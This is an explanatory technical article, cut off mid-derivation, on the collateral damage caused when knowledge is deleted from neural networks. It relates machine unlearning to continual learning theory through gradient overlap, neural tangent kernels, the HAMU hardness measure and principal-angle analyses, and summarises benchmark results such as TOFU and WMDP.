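# Collateral damage when knowledge is deleted from neural networks, and what continual learning theory says about it

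## What does it mean to delete knowledge from a network, and why compare it with continual learning?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained neural network so that chosen knowledge or training data no longer affects it, without retraining it from scratch. Retraining a large model for every deletion request would cost too much. Interest in unlearning grew out of privacy law, especially the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and has since spread to removing copyrighted books and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

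Deleting knowledge from a network often causes collateral damage, a loss of performance on knowledge that should have stayed. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) removed knowledge useful for bioweapons and cyberattacks from a language model. The model kept its grasp of college biology and computer science but lost much of its introductory virology and computer security. Researchers in continual learning, the study of networks that learn one thing after another, have worked on a closely related loss since the late 1980s, and much of the available theory comes from their work.

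### Parameters, loss, gradients and activations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple calculations. The adjustable numbers in those calculations are its parameters, or weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Most parameters are used to process most inputs, so changing them for one fact can alter the answer to a question about another. In a database, by contrast, each fact is stored in a separate record.

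The loss measures how badly the network's outputs fit the desired ones. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next word, averaged over a text. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one would have a loss of zero.

The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly moving all the parameters a small step against the gradient: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss and η is the step size.

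Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes between input and output. They differ from one input to the next, while the parameters of a finished model stay the same. In a single layer, a weight matrix W turns the incoming activations x into outputs h = Wx. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the gradient for one example in such a layer is δxᵀ, where δ is the slope of the loss with respect to h. A training step for that example therefore changes W's output for inputs that resemble x, but not for inputs at right angles to x.

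### What must go and what must stay

The forget set holds the examples whose influence or content an engineer wants to remove, and the retain set holds examples that represent everything the model should keep. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) adopts a strict definition in which the retain set is the rest of the training data, and a perfect deletion would yield a model that behaves like one trained on the retain set alone. For a model trained on trillions of words, an engineer can use only a small sample of the remaining data or a substitute from another source.

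The sample leaves gaps because nobody can list in advance all the knowledge that a deletion might damage. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the 1986 Challenger disaster as a topic to delete. After the deletion, the model should no longer know how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart, but it should still know when the same shuttle first flew, what happened to the shuttle Columbia, and how deep the ocean is at Challenger Deep. The first two facts to be kept are neighbouring knowledge, which is knowledge outside the forget set that is close to it in meaning or in the model's internal representation. The third shares only a word with the topic, but several methods still failed to distinguish the two.

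Most methods express the two wishes as one objective, which Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, write as a sum:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

The first term falls as the model gets worse at the forget set. The second is the ordinary loss on the retain set, weighted by λ ≥ 0. A typical training step draws examples from both sets and updates the model using the combined gradient.

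### The main ways to delete

**Gradient ascent** updates the model to increase its loss on the forget set, on the theory that this reverses the effect of earlier gradient descent. Used alone, it tends to ruin the model. Zhang and colleagues found that general performance quickly fell to zero and the outputs became gibberish, an effect they named "catastrophic collapse".

**Preference-style losses** come from methods that teach a model to favour one answer over another. Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO), which keeps only the disfavoured answer. Its loss for a forget example is (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), where r is the probability the current model gives the unwanted answer, divided by the probability the original model gave it. As r approaches zero, the loss flattens and the push to lower r further weakens. The constant β sets how soon this happens, and as β approaches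 zero the method becomes gradient ascent again.

**Random labeling** is a common method for image classifiers. It assigns a random class to each image in the forget set, then trains the network to minimize the loss as usual.

**Steering of internal representations** targets a network's activations instead of its answers. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes one such method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Training pushes the activations of forget examples at one chosen layer towards random directions and keeps those of retain examples at their original values.

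**Direct weight edits** change the parameters by arithmetic. The best-known version trains a copy of the model further on the data to be forgotten, subtracts the original weights from the copy's weights to get a "task vector", and then subtracts that vector from the original weights.

The word "deletion" overstates the outcome. According to *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), further training can quickly bring back supposedly forgotten knowledge, even when the new training data are harmless and unrelated. A model may therefore stop showing a piece of knowledge while its parameters still hold most of it.

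Four benchmarks for language models recur in this literature:

- TOFU, by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, tests whether a model can lose some of 200 invented authors while it keeps the other invented authors, real authors and general facts.
- MUSE, by Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, tests the removal of news articles and the Harry Potter books against six criteria, among them verbatim recall, traces that betray what the training data were, and general usefulness.
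- WMDP, by Li and colleagues, tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security with multiple-choice questions, alongside general exams that should not suffer.
- RWKU, by Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, tests the removal of 200 famous people, with 11,379 further questions on closely related subjects.

TOFU and MUSE first train a model on the material and then remove that knowledge. WMDP and RWKU target knowledge the model learned in its original training, which is closer to real use but makes one kind of measurement impractical.

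### Collateral damage against two yardsticks

How much damage a deletion does depends on what one compares the result with. The obvious comparison is with the original model: test the retained knowledge before and after, and count the drop. The other is with the retraining reference, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Some retained abilities lean on the deleted data, and any honest removal of those data will weaken them. Comparison with retraining takes this unavoidable part out:

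loss against original = loss against retraining + (score of original − score of retrained model)

In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. They deleted half of the training pictures of couches, then measured how well the model recognised new couches. The accuracies in the table are theirs, but the original model's score of 60% is an assumption made for this example.

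| Model | Accuracy on new couches | Loss against original (assumed 60%) | Loss against retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the deleted pictures | 49.6% | 10.4 points | 0 |
| Random labels | 50.2% | 9.8 points | −0.6 points |
| Gradient ascent | 31.0% | 29.0 points | 18.6 points |
| Further training on retained pictures only | 58.6% | 1.4 points | −9.0 points |

Random labels look harmful when compared with the original model, but the retrained model also recognises fewer new couches, because it was trained on fewer couches. The two differ by only 0.6 points on new couches, much smaller than the variation between runs, so random labels did no harm there relative to retraining. Gradient ascent does badly in both comparisons, but more than a third of its apparent damage would have come with any removal. The model in the last row looks best against the original because it kept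 much of what it should have lost. It still recognised 79% of the deleted pictures, compared with 47% for the retrained model.

The measured damage also depends on the choice of test. On the couch pictures that stayed in the training data, unlearning with random labels scored about 11 points lower than retraining, a drop that is not visible in the score on new couches.

Comparison with a model retrained without the deleted data is the better guide to avoidable harm, but retraining a large language model to check a single deletion is usually impractical. Studies of large pretrained models therefore mostly report performance drops relative to the original model, which overstate the avoidable harm when the kept knowledge depended on the deleted data. With small models, researchers can use both comparisons. Wybitul and colleagues measure damage relative to each model's own loss before the deletion,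 but they stop deleting biology knowledge soon after the model becomes worse at biology than a model that never saw the biology articles.

Retraining without the deleted data is also not the right standard for every purpose. It suits someone who withdraws a photograph of a couch and wants the model to behave as if it had never seen the image, though the retrained model may still recognise the couch. But someone who removes knowledge of pathogens wants the model to fail questions about them, even if it could have worked out the answers from other sources.

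### The correspondence with continual learning

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. It happens because gradient descent on the new task moves the parameters to wherever the new loss is low, and that loss does not measure performance on the old task. Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed that even a little training on new material wiped out much of the old. Researchers in the 1980s had hoped that forgetting would be mild. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the many small changes made for a new task would largely cancel out in their effect on the old ones.

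Deletion has the same structure as continual learning. The forget set and its forget loss correspond to the new task, and the retained knowledge corresponds to the old task.

| Continual learning | Deletion |
|---|---|
| New task | Forget set and its forget loss |
| Old tasks | Retained knowledge |
| Catastrophic forgetting | Collateral damage |
| Joint training on all tasks (the ideal) | Retraining reference (the ideal) |
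| Stored examples of old tasks | Retain set |

The word "forgetting" can be confusing here, because it refers to the failure that continual learning tries to prevent and also to the goal of unlearning.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Gradient-based Framework for Task-agnostic Continual Learning-Unlearning*, describe continual learning and deletion with one formula. The ideal model minimises the loss over all the data that should currently count. Learning a task adds data to that collection, and deletion removes data from it. In both cases, the engineer tries to reach the new minimum from the old one without retraining from scratch.

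The kinship also shows in the algebra. When a network that knows task A learns task B, the rules of probability give, up to a constant,

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A)

so good parameters are those that explain B and were already plausible given A. Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, rearranged the same identity for deletion:

log p(θ | retain) = −log p(forget | θ) + log p(θ | forget, retain)

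Only the sign of the first term has changed. For the second term they used elastic weight consolidation, a standard continual learning method that penalises changes to each parameter in proportion to how strongly the outputs depend on it. In their early experiments with image generators, this penalty was not enough, and the ability to draw the retained subjects faded over time. They then added replay, another continual learning method, which mixes examples of the old material into the new training, and the retained images improved. Continual learning methods therefore transfer to deletion, along with some of their weaknesses. Another such method is orthogonal projection, which removes the part of an update that would disturb the knowledge to be kept.

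### Where the comparison strains

Deleting knowledge trains a model towards something that contradicts what it has learned, whereas a new task in continual learning is usually compatible with the old ones. Van de Ven and colleagues illustrate this compatibility with a network that forgets its first task when it learns two in sequence, but learns both well when their examples are mixed together. One setting of the parameters can therefore serve both tasks, but it is difficult to find.

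For deletion, a model retrained without the forget set is also a solution that loses that set and keeps the rest. The usual training targets do not lead to this model, a problem Dolgova and Stich call "target mismatch". Their retrained model still labelled 47% of the deleted couch pictures correctly, whereas a label drawn evenly from 100 classes would be "couch" 1% of the time. Training on random labels therefore moves the model away from the predictions that retraining would have produced.

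The contradiction also affects the residual, the gap between the model's current output and the target an update trains it towards. When a network learns an ordinary task, the residual shrinks, and so do the updates. Gradient ascent has no target to reach, because the loss has no upper limit. Dolgova and Stich show that in linear regression every ascent step multiplies the error on a deleted example x by 1 + 2η‖x‖², so the error grows exponentially. Zhang and colleagues find that for a simple classifier the gradient keeps a constant size even after the model has stopped giving the right answer. A continual learning theorem that assumes the new task can be fitted alongside the old ones does not automatically cover gradient ascent.

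The other difference seems at first to make deletion easier, because some of the old data are often still available. Continual learning usually assumes that the old data are gone, apart from a small store of saved examples. An engineer who deletes a class from an image classifier may still have all the training data for the other classes, and can compute gradients and activations on them directly instead of relying on old summaries. Language models fall between these two cases. TOFU comes with a complete retain set for its invented authors, while RWKU supplies neither a forget text nor a retain text, on the grounds that the training data of most open models are inaccessible.

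Access to only part of the data protects only the knowledge which that part represents. In the experiments of Wybitul and colleagues, deleting biology damaged medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are closely related to it but were left out of the training, more than it damaged the topics in the retain set. The natural remedy is to add related knowledge to the retain set, but this can undo the deletion. Li and colleagues had collected retain texts on biology and computer security for this purpose, but they used general Wikipedia text instead because retain data too similar to the forget set retaught the model what it had just lost.

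## When does an update aimed at one fact change another?

A training step aimed at one fact changes the loss on another whenever the gradients for the two are not at right angles. For a small step, the inner product of the two gradients gives the size and sign of the change.

### The first-order rule

Write g_f for the gradient of the forget loss and g_r for the gradient of the retain loss, both at the current parameters θ. One step of gradient ascent on the forget set moves the parameters by Δθ = η g_f, where η is the step size. Over a short distance a smooth loss is almost flat like a tilted plane, so it changes by its gradient times the move:

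change in forget loss ≈ g_f · Δθ = η‖g_f‖²

change in retain loss ≈ g_r · Δθ = η(g_r · g_f)

The inner product g_r · g_f multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. When it is positive, the retain loss rises with the forget loss. When it is negative, the deletion step improves the retained knowledge, and when it is zero, the retain loss does not change, to this order of approximation.

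If a network has two parameters, with g_f = (3, 4), g_r = (4, 3) and η = 0.01, the step is (0.03, 0.04). It raises the forget loss by 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 and the retain loss by 0.01 × 24 = 0.24, so the unintended effect is nearly as large as the intended one. Both gradients have length 5, so the cosine of the angle between them is 24/25 = 0.96, and the angle is about 16 degrees. If g_r were (4, −3), the inner product would be zero.

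The approximation drops a term that depends on how sharply the loss curves. In *How Hard Can It Be?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) bound this term for a step that follows a loss's own gradient. Its share of the change in that loss is at most half the step size times the largest curvature. With a step size of 0.0001 and curvatures below 200, which they take as typical for image classifiers, the share is under 1%. The approximation may be less accurate for the retain loss, which the step does not follow, because when g_r · g_f is close to zero the dropped term may account for most of the change in that loss.

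A total near zero can also come from opposing parts that cancel. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) splits the update of a weight matrix into separate directions and applies the same sign rule to each. It shows that a small move along any direction where the forget and retain gradients conflict strongly can improve one objective only by worsening the other.

### The same quantity for outputs

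A rule about losses does not directly answer whether the model will give a different output. Suppose the network has a single output f(x) and the loss is half the squared residual, ½(f(x) − y)². The gradient of this loss is the residual f(x) − y times the gradient of the output, ∇f(x). A descent step on input x therefore changes the output for another input x′ by

change in f(x′) ≈ −η · K(x′, x) · (f(x) − y), where K(x′, x) = ∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)

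K is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). The residual scales the update, and the kernel determines how much that update changes the output at x′.

The two rules are connected, because for one forget example and one retained example, g_r · g_f equals the kernel between them times both residuals. This product can therefore be small either because the examples have little to do with each other or because the model already fits the retained example so well that its loss gradient has vanished. In the second case, the update still moves the retained output. For example, if the output gradients are (3, 4) and (4, 3), the forget residual is 1 and the retained residual is 0, a step of size 0.01 moves the retained output by 0.24 and raises its loss by about 0.03. The first-order rule for losses gives a change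 of zero. This case is probably common, because a well-trained model fits most of its training data closely.

Models with similar losses can produce very different outputs. In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) used four iterative methods to delete one digit from small classifiers trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. All four methods ended with a forget loss between 4.37 and 4.40 and zero accuracy on the deleted digit. Yet the distance between their outputs on the deleted images and those of a retrained model varied by a factor of about 58 across the methods.

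A language model has one output score for every word piece in its vocabulary, so the kernel becomes a matrix. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) writes the one-step change in the log-probabilities as a product of three factors. The right factor is the push from the training example, the middle factor is the kernel, and the left factor turns changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) notes that when the change is written for probabilities instead, the left factor shrinks as predictions become more confident, so the same shift in scores moves a confident prediction less than a less confident one.

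The kernel depends on the current parameters, so it generally changes as the network trains. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) restates a theorem, proved by Jacot and colleagues, that gives an exception. When the layers of a simple network become infinitely wide, the kernel converges to a form that depends only on the number of layers and stays fixed during training. In this lazy regime, the network behaves like a linear model in its parameters.

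How close a real model comes to the lazy regime has to be measured. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the kernel stayed fairly stable during training in an MNIST example, and uses a separate example to show how the push from the training examples gradually changes. For language models, *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses fine-tuning by replacing the model with its linear expansion around the pretrained parameters. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* relies on the weaker property, found in earlier work, that the relative influence of one training example on other inputs stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. *On Unlearning for Time-series Forecasting* (2026) cautions that networks of ordinary width learn new features as they train, which generally makes their predictions differ from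 the kernel's.

### How much harm must one step do?

Gradient ascent is only one way to raise the forget loss, and some other step might raise it enough while doing less damage. Chen and colleagues made this into an optimisation problem. Fix the rise Q that the step must achieve and the greatest length R that it may have, then look for the least harmful step:

minimise g_r · Δθ, subject to g_f · Δθ ≥ Q and ‖Δθ‖ ≤ R

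The limit R keeps the step within the region where the linear approximation is accurate. If Q exceeds R‖g_f‖, the problem has no solution, because even a step of length R along g_f achieves less than Q.

Chen and colleagues call κ = g_r · g_f the hardness measure. With the lengths of the two gradients held fixed, the least possible harm never falls as κ rises. The solution changes form at one threshold, κ₁ = −Q‖g_r‖/R. Below it, the gradients oppose each other so strongly that ordinary training on the retain set already raises the forget loss by Q, and the best step runs directly against g_r. Above it, the best step has two parts: a push along g_f that is just long enough to deliver Q, and a move that spends the remaining length on lowering the retain loss without touching the forget loss. The retain loss then changes by

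κQ/‖g_f‖² − ‖g_r⊥‖ · √(R² − Q²/‖g_f‖²)

where g_r⊥ is the part of g_r at right angles to g_f. Harm becomes unavoidable when this expression is positive, which happens exactly when κ exceeds

κ₂ = √(‖g_r‖²‖g_f‖² − Q²‖g_r‖²/R²)

A simpler test applies when κ is positive. If α is the angle between the two gradients, a harmless step exists as long as Q ≤ R‖g_f‖ sin α. This is because a step that does not change the retain loss must be perpendicular to g_r, and at most a fraction sin α of its length can point along g_f.

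In the two-parameter example, we set R to 0.05, the length of the gradient ascent step above. The sine of the angle is 0.28, so the limit is Q = 0.05 × 5 × 0.28 = 0.07. The hardness κ stays at 24, and only the demand changes.

| Required rise in forget loss, Q | Threshold κ₂ | Least harmful step | Change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 24 | (−0.03, 0.04) | 0 |
| 0.15 | 20 | (−0.014, 0.048) | +0.088 |
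| 0.20 | 15 | (0, 0.05) | +0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0 | (0.03, 0.04) | +0.24 |

At Q = 0.07 the best step is at right angles to g_r, which is also the idea behind orthogonal projection. At Q = 0.20 every step within the allowed length does some harm, but the best step does less (0.15) than a gradient ascent step shortened to give the same rise (0.192). At Q = 0.25 the rise requires the full allowed length, and gradient ascent is the only option.

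Here, "unavoidable" applies only to a single step of limited length. Three harmless steps that each raise the forget loss by 0.07 would raise it by 0.21 in total if the gradients stayed the same, but they would move the weights three times as far. Unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction, there is always a small harmless step that raises the forget loss. κ₂ is therefore closer to a measure of how fast one kind of knowledge can be removed without harming the other than of whether the two can be separated.

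The measure also uses the average gradient over the retain set, so it shows no conflict when a step worsens recall of one retained fact and improves recall of another by the same amount. It can therefore miss collateral damage, which usually means the loss of particular facts.

### Tests of the hardness measure

Chen and colleagues built the solution into an algorithm called HAMU, for hardness-aware multi-objective unlearning, which has two versions. At each step, HAMU-Q estimates κ from a batch of forget examples and a batch of retain examples, takes the least harmful step, and stops if κ exceeds κ₂. It guarantees a rise in the forget loss as far as the linear approximation holds. HAMU-U requires a minimum improvement on the retain set and raises the forget loss as much as that allows.

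The image experiments used ResNet-20, a small classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training pictures in ten equal classes. The forget set began as one entire class. The researchers then replaced 25%, 50%, 75% or all of it with pictures drawn at random from the remaining data, making it increasingly similar to the retain set. Across these five mixtures, the estimated κ rose almost linearly with the share of random pictures, with correlations of 0.994 for HAMU-Q and 0.986 for HAMU-U.

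Deletion became harder as κ rose, both for HAMU and for rival methods. When the forget set was a whole class, both versions of HAMU improved the forget loss and the retain loss together, and so did gradient difference, which combines ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set. When 75% of the forget set was random pictures, only HAMU made a noticeable gain on either objective without losing on the other. At 100%, no method could delete the forget set without damaging retained knowledge. HAMU-Q damaged that knowledge, and HAMU-U failed to delete. Hardness also rose during a run, perhaps because the easy update directions had been used up. The stopping rule prevented most of the wasted updates, though in one run it acted slightly after the retain loss had begun to worsen.

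For language, they used a Llama-2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, trained on a variant of TOFU with 400 question-and-answer pairs to forget and 3,600 to retain. Adding paraphrases of the forget examples to the retain set raised the average κ from 0.00040 to 0.00061. In a separate comparison with a standard optimiser, they measured how often each model predicted the next word piece correctly.

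| Method | Accuracy on retain set | Accuracy on forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 92.4% | 90.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Gradient difference | 76.9% | 48.5% |
| HAMU-U | 93.1% | 66.3% |
| HAMU-Q | 97.6% | 75.4% |

HAMU is the only method in the table that avoided damage to the retain set, but it removed much less. After HAMU-Q the model still predicted three quarters of the forget set's word pieces, so part of its advantage may come from forgetting less. A fairer comparison would match the methods on how much they forget. The rise above 92.4% happened because HAMU trains on the retain set, and further training on that set alone reached 99.7%. The table therefore gives no information about neighbouring knowledge outside the retain set.

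The language experiments also showed the limits of the linear approximation. In one, HAMU-U slightly increased the retain loss, even though its constraint required a decrease. A smaller step size removed the violation.

### From one step to a whole training run

A deletion may take hundreds of steps, and the gradients can turn after each one. In linear regression they cannot turn in any way that matters, because the output is x · θ and its gradient is always the input x. Dolgova and Stich used this case to follow gradient ascent on one deleted example x_f all the way through. After T steps, the output for a retained example x_q has moved by

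(x_q · x_f / ‖x_f‖²) · ((1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)ᵀ − 1) · e_f

where the superscript T is the number of steps and e_f is the error on the deleted example at the start. With x_f = (3, 4), x_q = (4, 3) and η = 0.01, each step multiplies the deleted example's error by 1.5. Five steps turn an error of 0.1 into 0.76, a change of 0.66, and the retained output moves by 0.63. It moves 96% as far as the deleted output at every point of the run.

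This moves some retained examples' outputs closer to their targets and others further away, depending on the sign of each example's error. Dolgova and Stich averaged over random noise in the data and found that these gains and losses nearly cancel, leaving an excess loss, relative to retraining, proportional to (x_q · x_f)². Because of the square, a strongly negative inner product does as much harm on average as a strongly positive one. Under the one-step rule, a negative inner product can instead mean either benefit or harm, depending on the two residuals.

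*A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (Doan, Bennani and colleagues, 2021) extended this kind of calculation to neural networks and to whole tasks. Its formula assumes the lazy regime, in which the output gradients stay as they were at the start of training. Real networks can depart from this, and large transformers may do so considerably.

Stack the output gradients of the old task's examples as the rows of a matrix φ(X_S), and do the same for the new task to get φ(X_N). In the lazy regime, any parameter change Δθ moves the old outputs by φ(X_S)Δθ. Doan and colleagues define forgetting as the sum of the squares of these movements. They then split each matrix by singular value decomposition, φ(X) = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in parameter space that together span the task's gradients, and Σ lists how strongly the outputs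 respond along each of them. If the network trains on the new task until it converges, the forgetting is

‖U_S Σ_S O M ỹ‖², where O = V_Sᵀ V_N

The factors are easiest to follow from right to left, in the order in which the damage arises:

- ỹ is the residual on the new task before training starts. If the model already gives the desired outputs, ỹ is zero and so is the forgetting.
- M = Σ_N(Σ_N² + λI)⁻¹U_Nᵀ turns the residual into distances along the new task's directions. The constant λ penalises large parameter changes, which mostly restrains movement along directions where the outputs respond weakly.
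- O is the overlap matrix. Each entry is the inner product of one old direction with one new direction, so O picks out the part of the movement that the old task can register.
- Σ_S stretches that part according to how strongly the old outputs respond to it.
- U_S spreads the result over the individual old examples without changing its total size.

The formula also applies to deletion with random labels, which treats the relabeled forget set as the new task. It does not cover gradient ascent, which never converges.

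The overlap matrix O generalises the cosine from two vectors to two subspaces. Because the columns of V_S and V_N are orthonormal, any unit vector u in the old task's subspace can be written as V_S a, and any unit vector v in the new task's subspace as V_N b, where a and b are also unit vectors. The cosine of the angle between u and v is then u · v = aᵀOb. Its largest possible value is the largest singular value of O, which is therefore the cosine of the smallest angle between the subspaces. Repeating the search among directions perpendicular to that pair gives the next singular value, and so on. The angles whose cosines are these singular values are called the principal angles. For example, two planes that cross in ordinary space have a first principal angle of zero, because they share a line, and a second equal to the angle at which they cross.

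Replacing each factor by its largest possible effect gives a bound:

forgetting ≤ σ² · cos²(α₁) · ‖Mỹ‖²

where σ is the largest entry of Σ_S and α₁ is the smallest principal angle. With one example in each task, output gradients (4, 3) and (3, 4), and no penalty λ, the overlap matrix is the single number 0.96. Moving the deleted output by 1 then moves the retained output by 0.96, and the bound is exact.

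With many examples, the bound is much looser. If the subspaces share a single direction, cos²(α₁) is 1, even when the new task requires no movement along that direction. For a given Mỹ, small overlap therefore guarantees little forgetting, but forgetting can also be small when the overlap is large. For several later tasks, Doan and colleagues add up one such term per task, but their proof omits a factor of m, the number of later tasks. The factor is needed because the squared length of a sum of m vectors can reach m times the sum of their squared lengths, though for a single deletion it is just 1.

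In their experiments, forgetting was generally greater when overlap was greater. They trained small networks on two sequences of 15 tasks, each task a version of MNIST. One sequence rotated the digits by a further 5 degrees with each task, and the other shuffled the pixels in a different random way for each task. The shuffled tasks share almost no structure, and their overlap was far smaller. With ordinary training, the networks lost an average of 14.9 percentage points of accuracy on earlier shuffled tasks and 29.6 points on earlier rotated ones.

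Overlap alone also cannot explain one result from the rotated sequence. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen to 25.6% on the first version but was still 93.3% on the fourteenth, which differs from the last by only 5 degrees. The network forgot the most similar task least. This is partly confounded, because only one task came after the fourteenth, but the formula provides a second reason. A network that reads digits at one angle makes few mistakes when they are rotated by 5 degrees, so the residual ỹ is small even if the overlap is large.

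These networks did not satisfy the lazy assumption very well either. Doan and colleagues found that the kernel kept changing from task to task on the MNIST sequences. It stayed nearly constant after the first task only on a sequence made from CIFAR-100.

### When the retain set takes part in the training

Doan's formula describes a new task that trains alone. Most deletion methods also train on the retain set, which pulls the model back whenever the retained outputs drift. Zhao and colleagues solved this combined case for linear regression and measured the result against the retraining reference. Their objective is the retain loss minus ρ times the forget loss, where ρ sets how hard the method pushes. At its minimum, the output for any input x_a differs from that of the retrained model by

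(ρ/n) · K_af · (I − (ρ/n)K_ff)⁻¹ · e_f

where n is the number of training examples and e_f is the retrained model's own error on the forget set. K_af is a modified kernel, x_aᵀH_r⁻¹x_f, which Zhao and colleagues call leverage. The matrix H_r describes how steeply the retain loss rises in each direction. Inverting it shrinks the overlap along directions that the retained data hold firmly in place and enlarges it along directions they leave loose.

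The two-vector example shows how much this can matter. Let (3, 4) be the deleted input and (4, 3) the only retained one, with ρ = 0.1 and a small penalty of 0.5 on the size of the parameters. Add a neighbouring input (1.76, 4.68) that is missing from the retain set. It has the same length as the retained input and the same inner product of 24 with the deleted one, so the plain kernel does not distinguish them. After the deletion, however, the retained input's output is off by 0.13e_f and the neighbour's by 0.63e_f. Dolgova and Stich similarly proved that, in their model with random labels, training on the full retain set can restore the outputs that retraining would give on every retained example and still leave an error on nearby inputs. This agrees with the damage that Wybitul and colleagues found outside the retain set.

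The middle factor describes amplification. K_ff is large when the forget examples are unlike anything in the retain set. The error grows without limit as (ρ/n)K_ff approaches 1, which it reaches at ρ ≈ 0.35 in the example. Beyond that point the objective has no minimum, and training diverges.

Zhao and colleagues compared deleting a whole MNIST digit with deleting 200 random images. The residual was 4.6 times as large for the digit, while their two measures of leverage were only 1.6 and 1.3 times as large. With gradient difference, the average error on retained outputs was 0.009 for the random images and 0.031 for the digit, with wide variation between runs. In this comparison, the residual seems to account for more of the extra damage than leverage does.

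They also tested whether the formula, extended to neural networks by a local approximation, predicts which retained outputs will change. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.72 and 0.97 for methods that include a retain loss. The conditions were favourable, since the search started from the retrained model and ended very close to it. For gradient ascent alone, the correlation was between −0.11 and 0.29, too low for the prediction to be useful.

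Leverage scores are a weaker predictor at the scale of a language model. Zhao and colleagues computed approximate scores for TOFU on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters before deleting anything. They then compared the scores with how much three deletion methods disturbed each retain example, and found rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. That is well above chance, but ranking the examples by loss or gradient length worked about as well.

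## Is the most similar knowledge always hit hardest?

When a network learns a new task, the old knowledge most similar to that task often survives well, and moderately similar knowledge is damaged most. Deletion probably works differently. The damage in both cases depends on overlap and on the residual, but in deletion the residual does not shrink as similarity rises, so the most similar knowledge should be damaged most. The available experiments on image classifiers mostly fit this prediction.

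### Why forgetting can peak at intermediate similarity

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, studied a linear model that learns several tasks in turn. The model has more parameters than any task needs, so many parameter settings fit a given task perfectly. Together these settings form a flat set, such as a line or a plane. Gradient descent, run until it converges, moves the parameters to the nearest point of the new task's set. Learning a task is therefore a projection:

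w_new − w* = P(w_old − w*)

Here w* is a parameter setting that fits every task, and P keeps only the directions that the new task does not constrain. Evron and colleagues assume that such a w* exists. A projection never moves the parameters further from w*, but the model can still forget, because the nearest point that fits the new task may no longer fit the old one.

The case of one example per task shows where the damage comes from. Let x₁ and x₂ be two inputs of length 1, separated by an angle θ, and let w* have length at most 1. After the model has learned x₁, its parameters can differ from w* only at right angles to x₁. Its error on x₂ is then at most sin θ. Correcting that error moves the output for x₁ by cos θ times as much, so in the worst case the squared error on the old example becomes

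cos²θ · sin²θ

The first factor is the squared overlap and the second is the squared residual. At an angle of zero, the two inputs are identical, so the model already gives the right answer and there is nothing to correct. At 90 degrees, the residual is largest, but the correction does not affect x₁. The damage peaks at 45 degrees, where the product is 0.25.

For tasks with many examples, the same expression applies to each principal angle between them. Evron and colleagues proved that two tasks cause no forgetting, whatever their labels, if and only if every principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees. This seems to contradict Doan and colleagues, who associated greater similarity with more forgetting. Evron and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a loose upper bound in the earlier work.

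Repetition changes which angle is worst. If the model alternates between the two tasks for k rounds of training in total, the expression becomes (cos²θ)^(k−1) · sin²θ. After ten passes through both tasks (k = 20), the worst angle has shifted from 45 degrees to about 13 degrees, and the peak value has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.019. The shift happens because repeated training removes error quickly when the angle is large, but takes many rounds to remove the small error left when the tasks are nearly aligned.

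### How the number of parameters changes the pattern

Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, showed that the peak in the middle appears only when the model has many spare parameters. They also used a linear model and two tasks. The first task can have any data, with p parameters to fit them and d independent directions among the inputs. The second task keeps the same labels but rotates the inputs at random within a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions. Two ratios describe the situation:

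- α = m/p measures dissimilarity. At 0 the tasks are identical, and at 1 the rotation affects every direction.
- β = 1 − d/p measures overparameterisation. It is 0 at the interpolation threshold, where the data use every available direction, and approaches 1 as the parameters far outnumber those directions.

Forgetting is the squared error on the first task after training on the second. Goldfarb and colleagues averaged it over the random rotations, took the worst case over all possible first tasks with the same p and d, and divided by the scale of the data and of the solution. For large p, the result is

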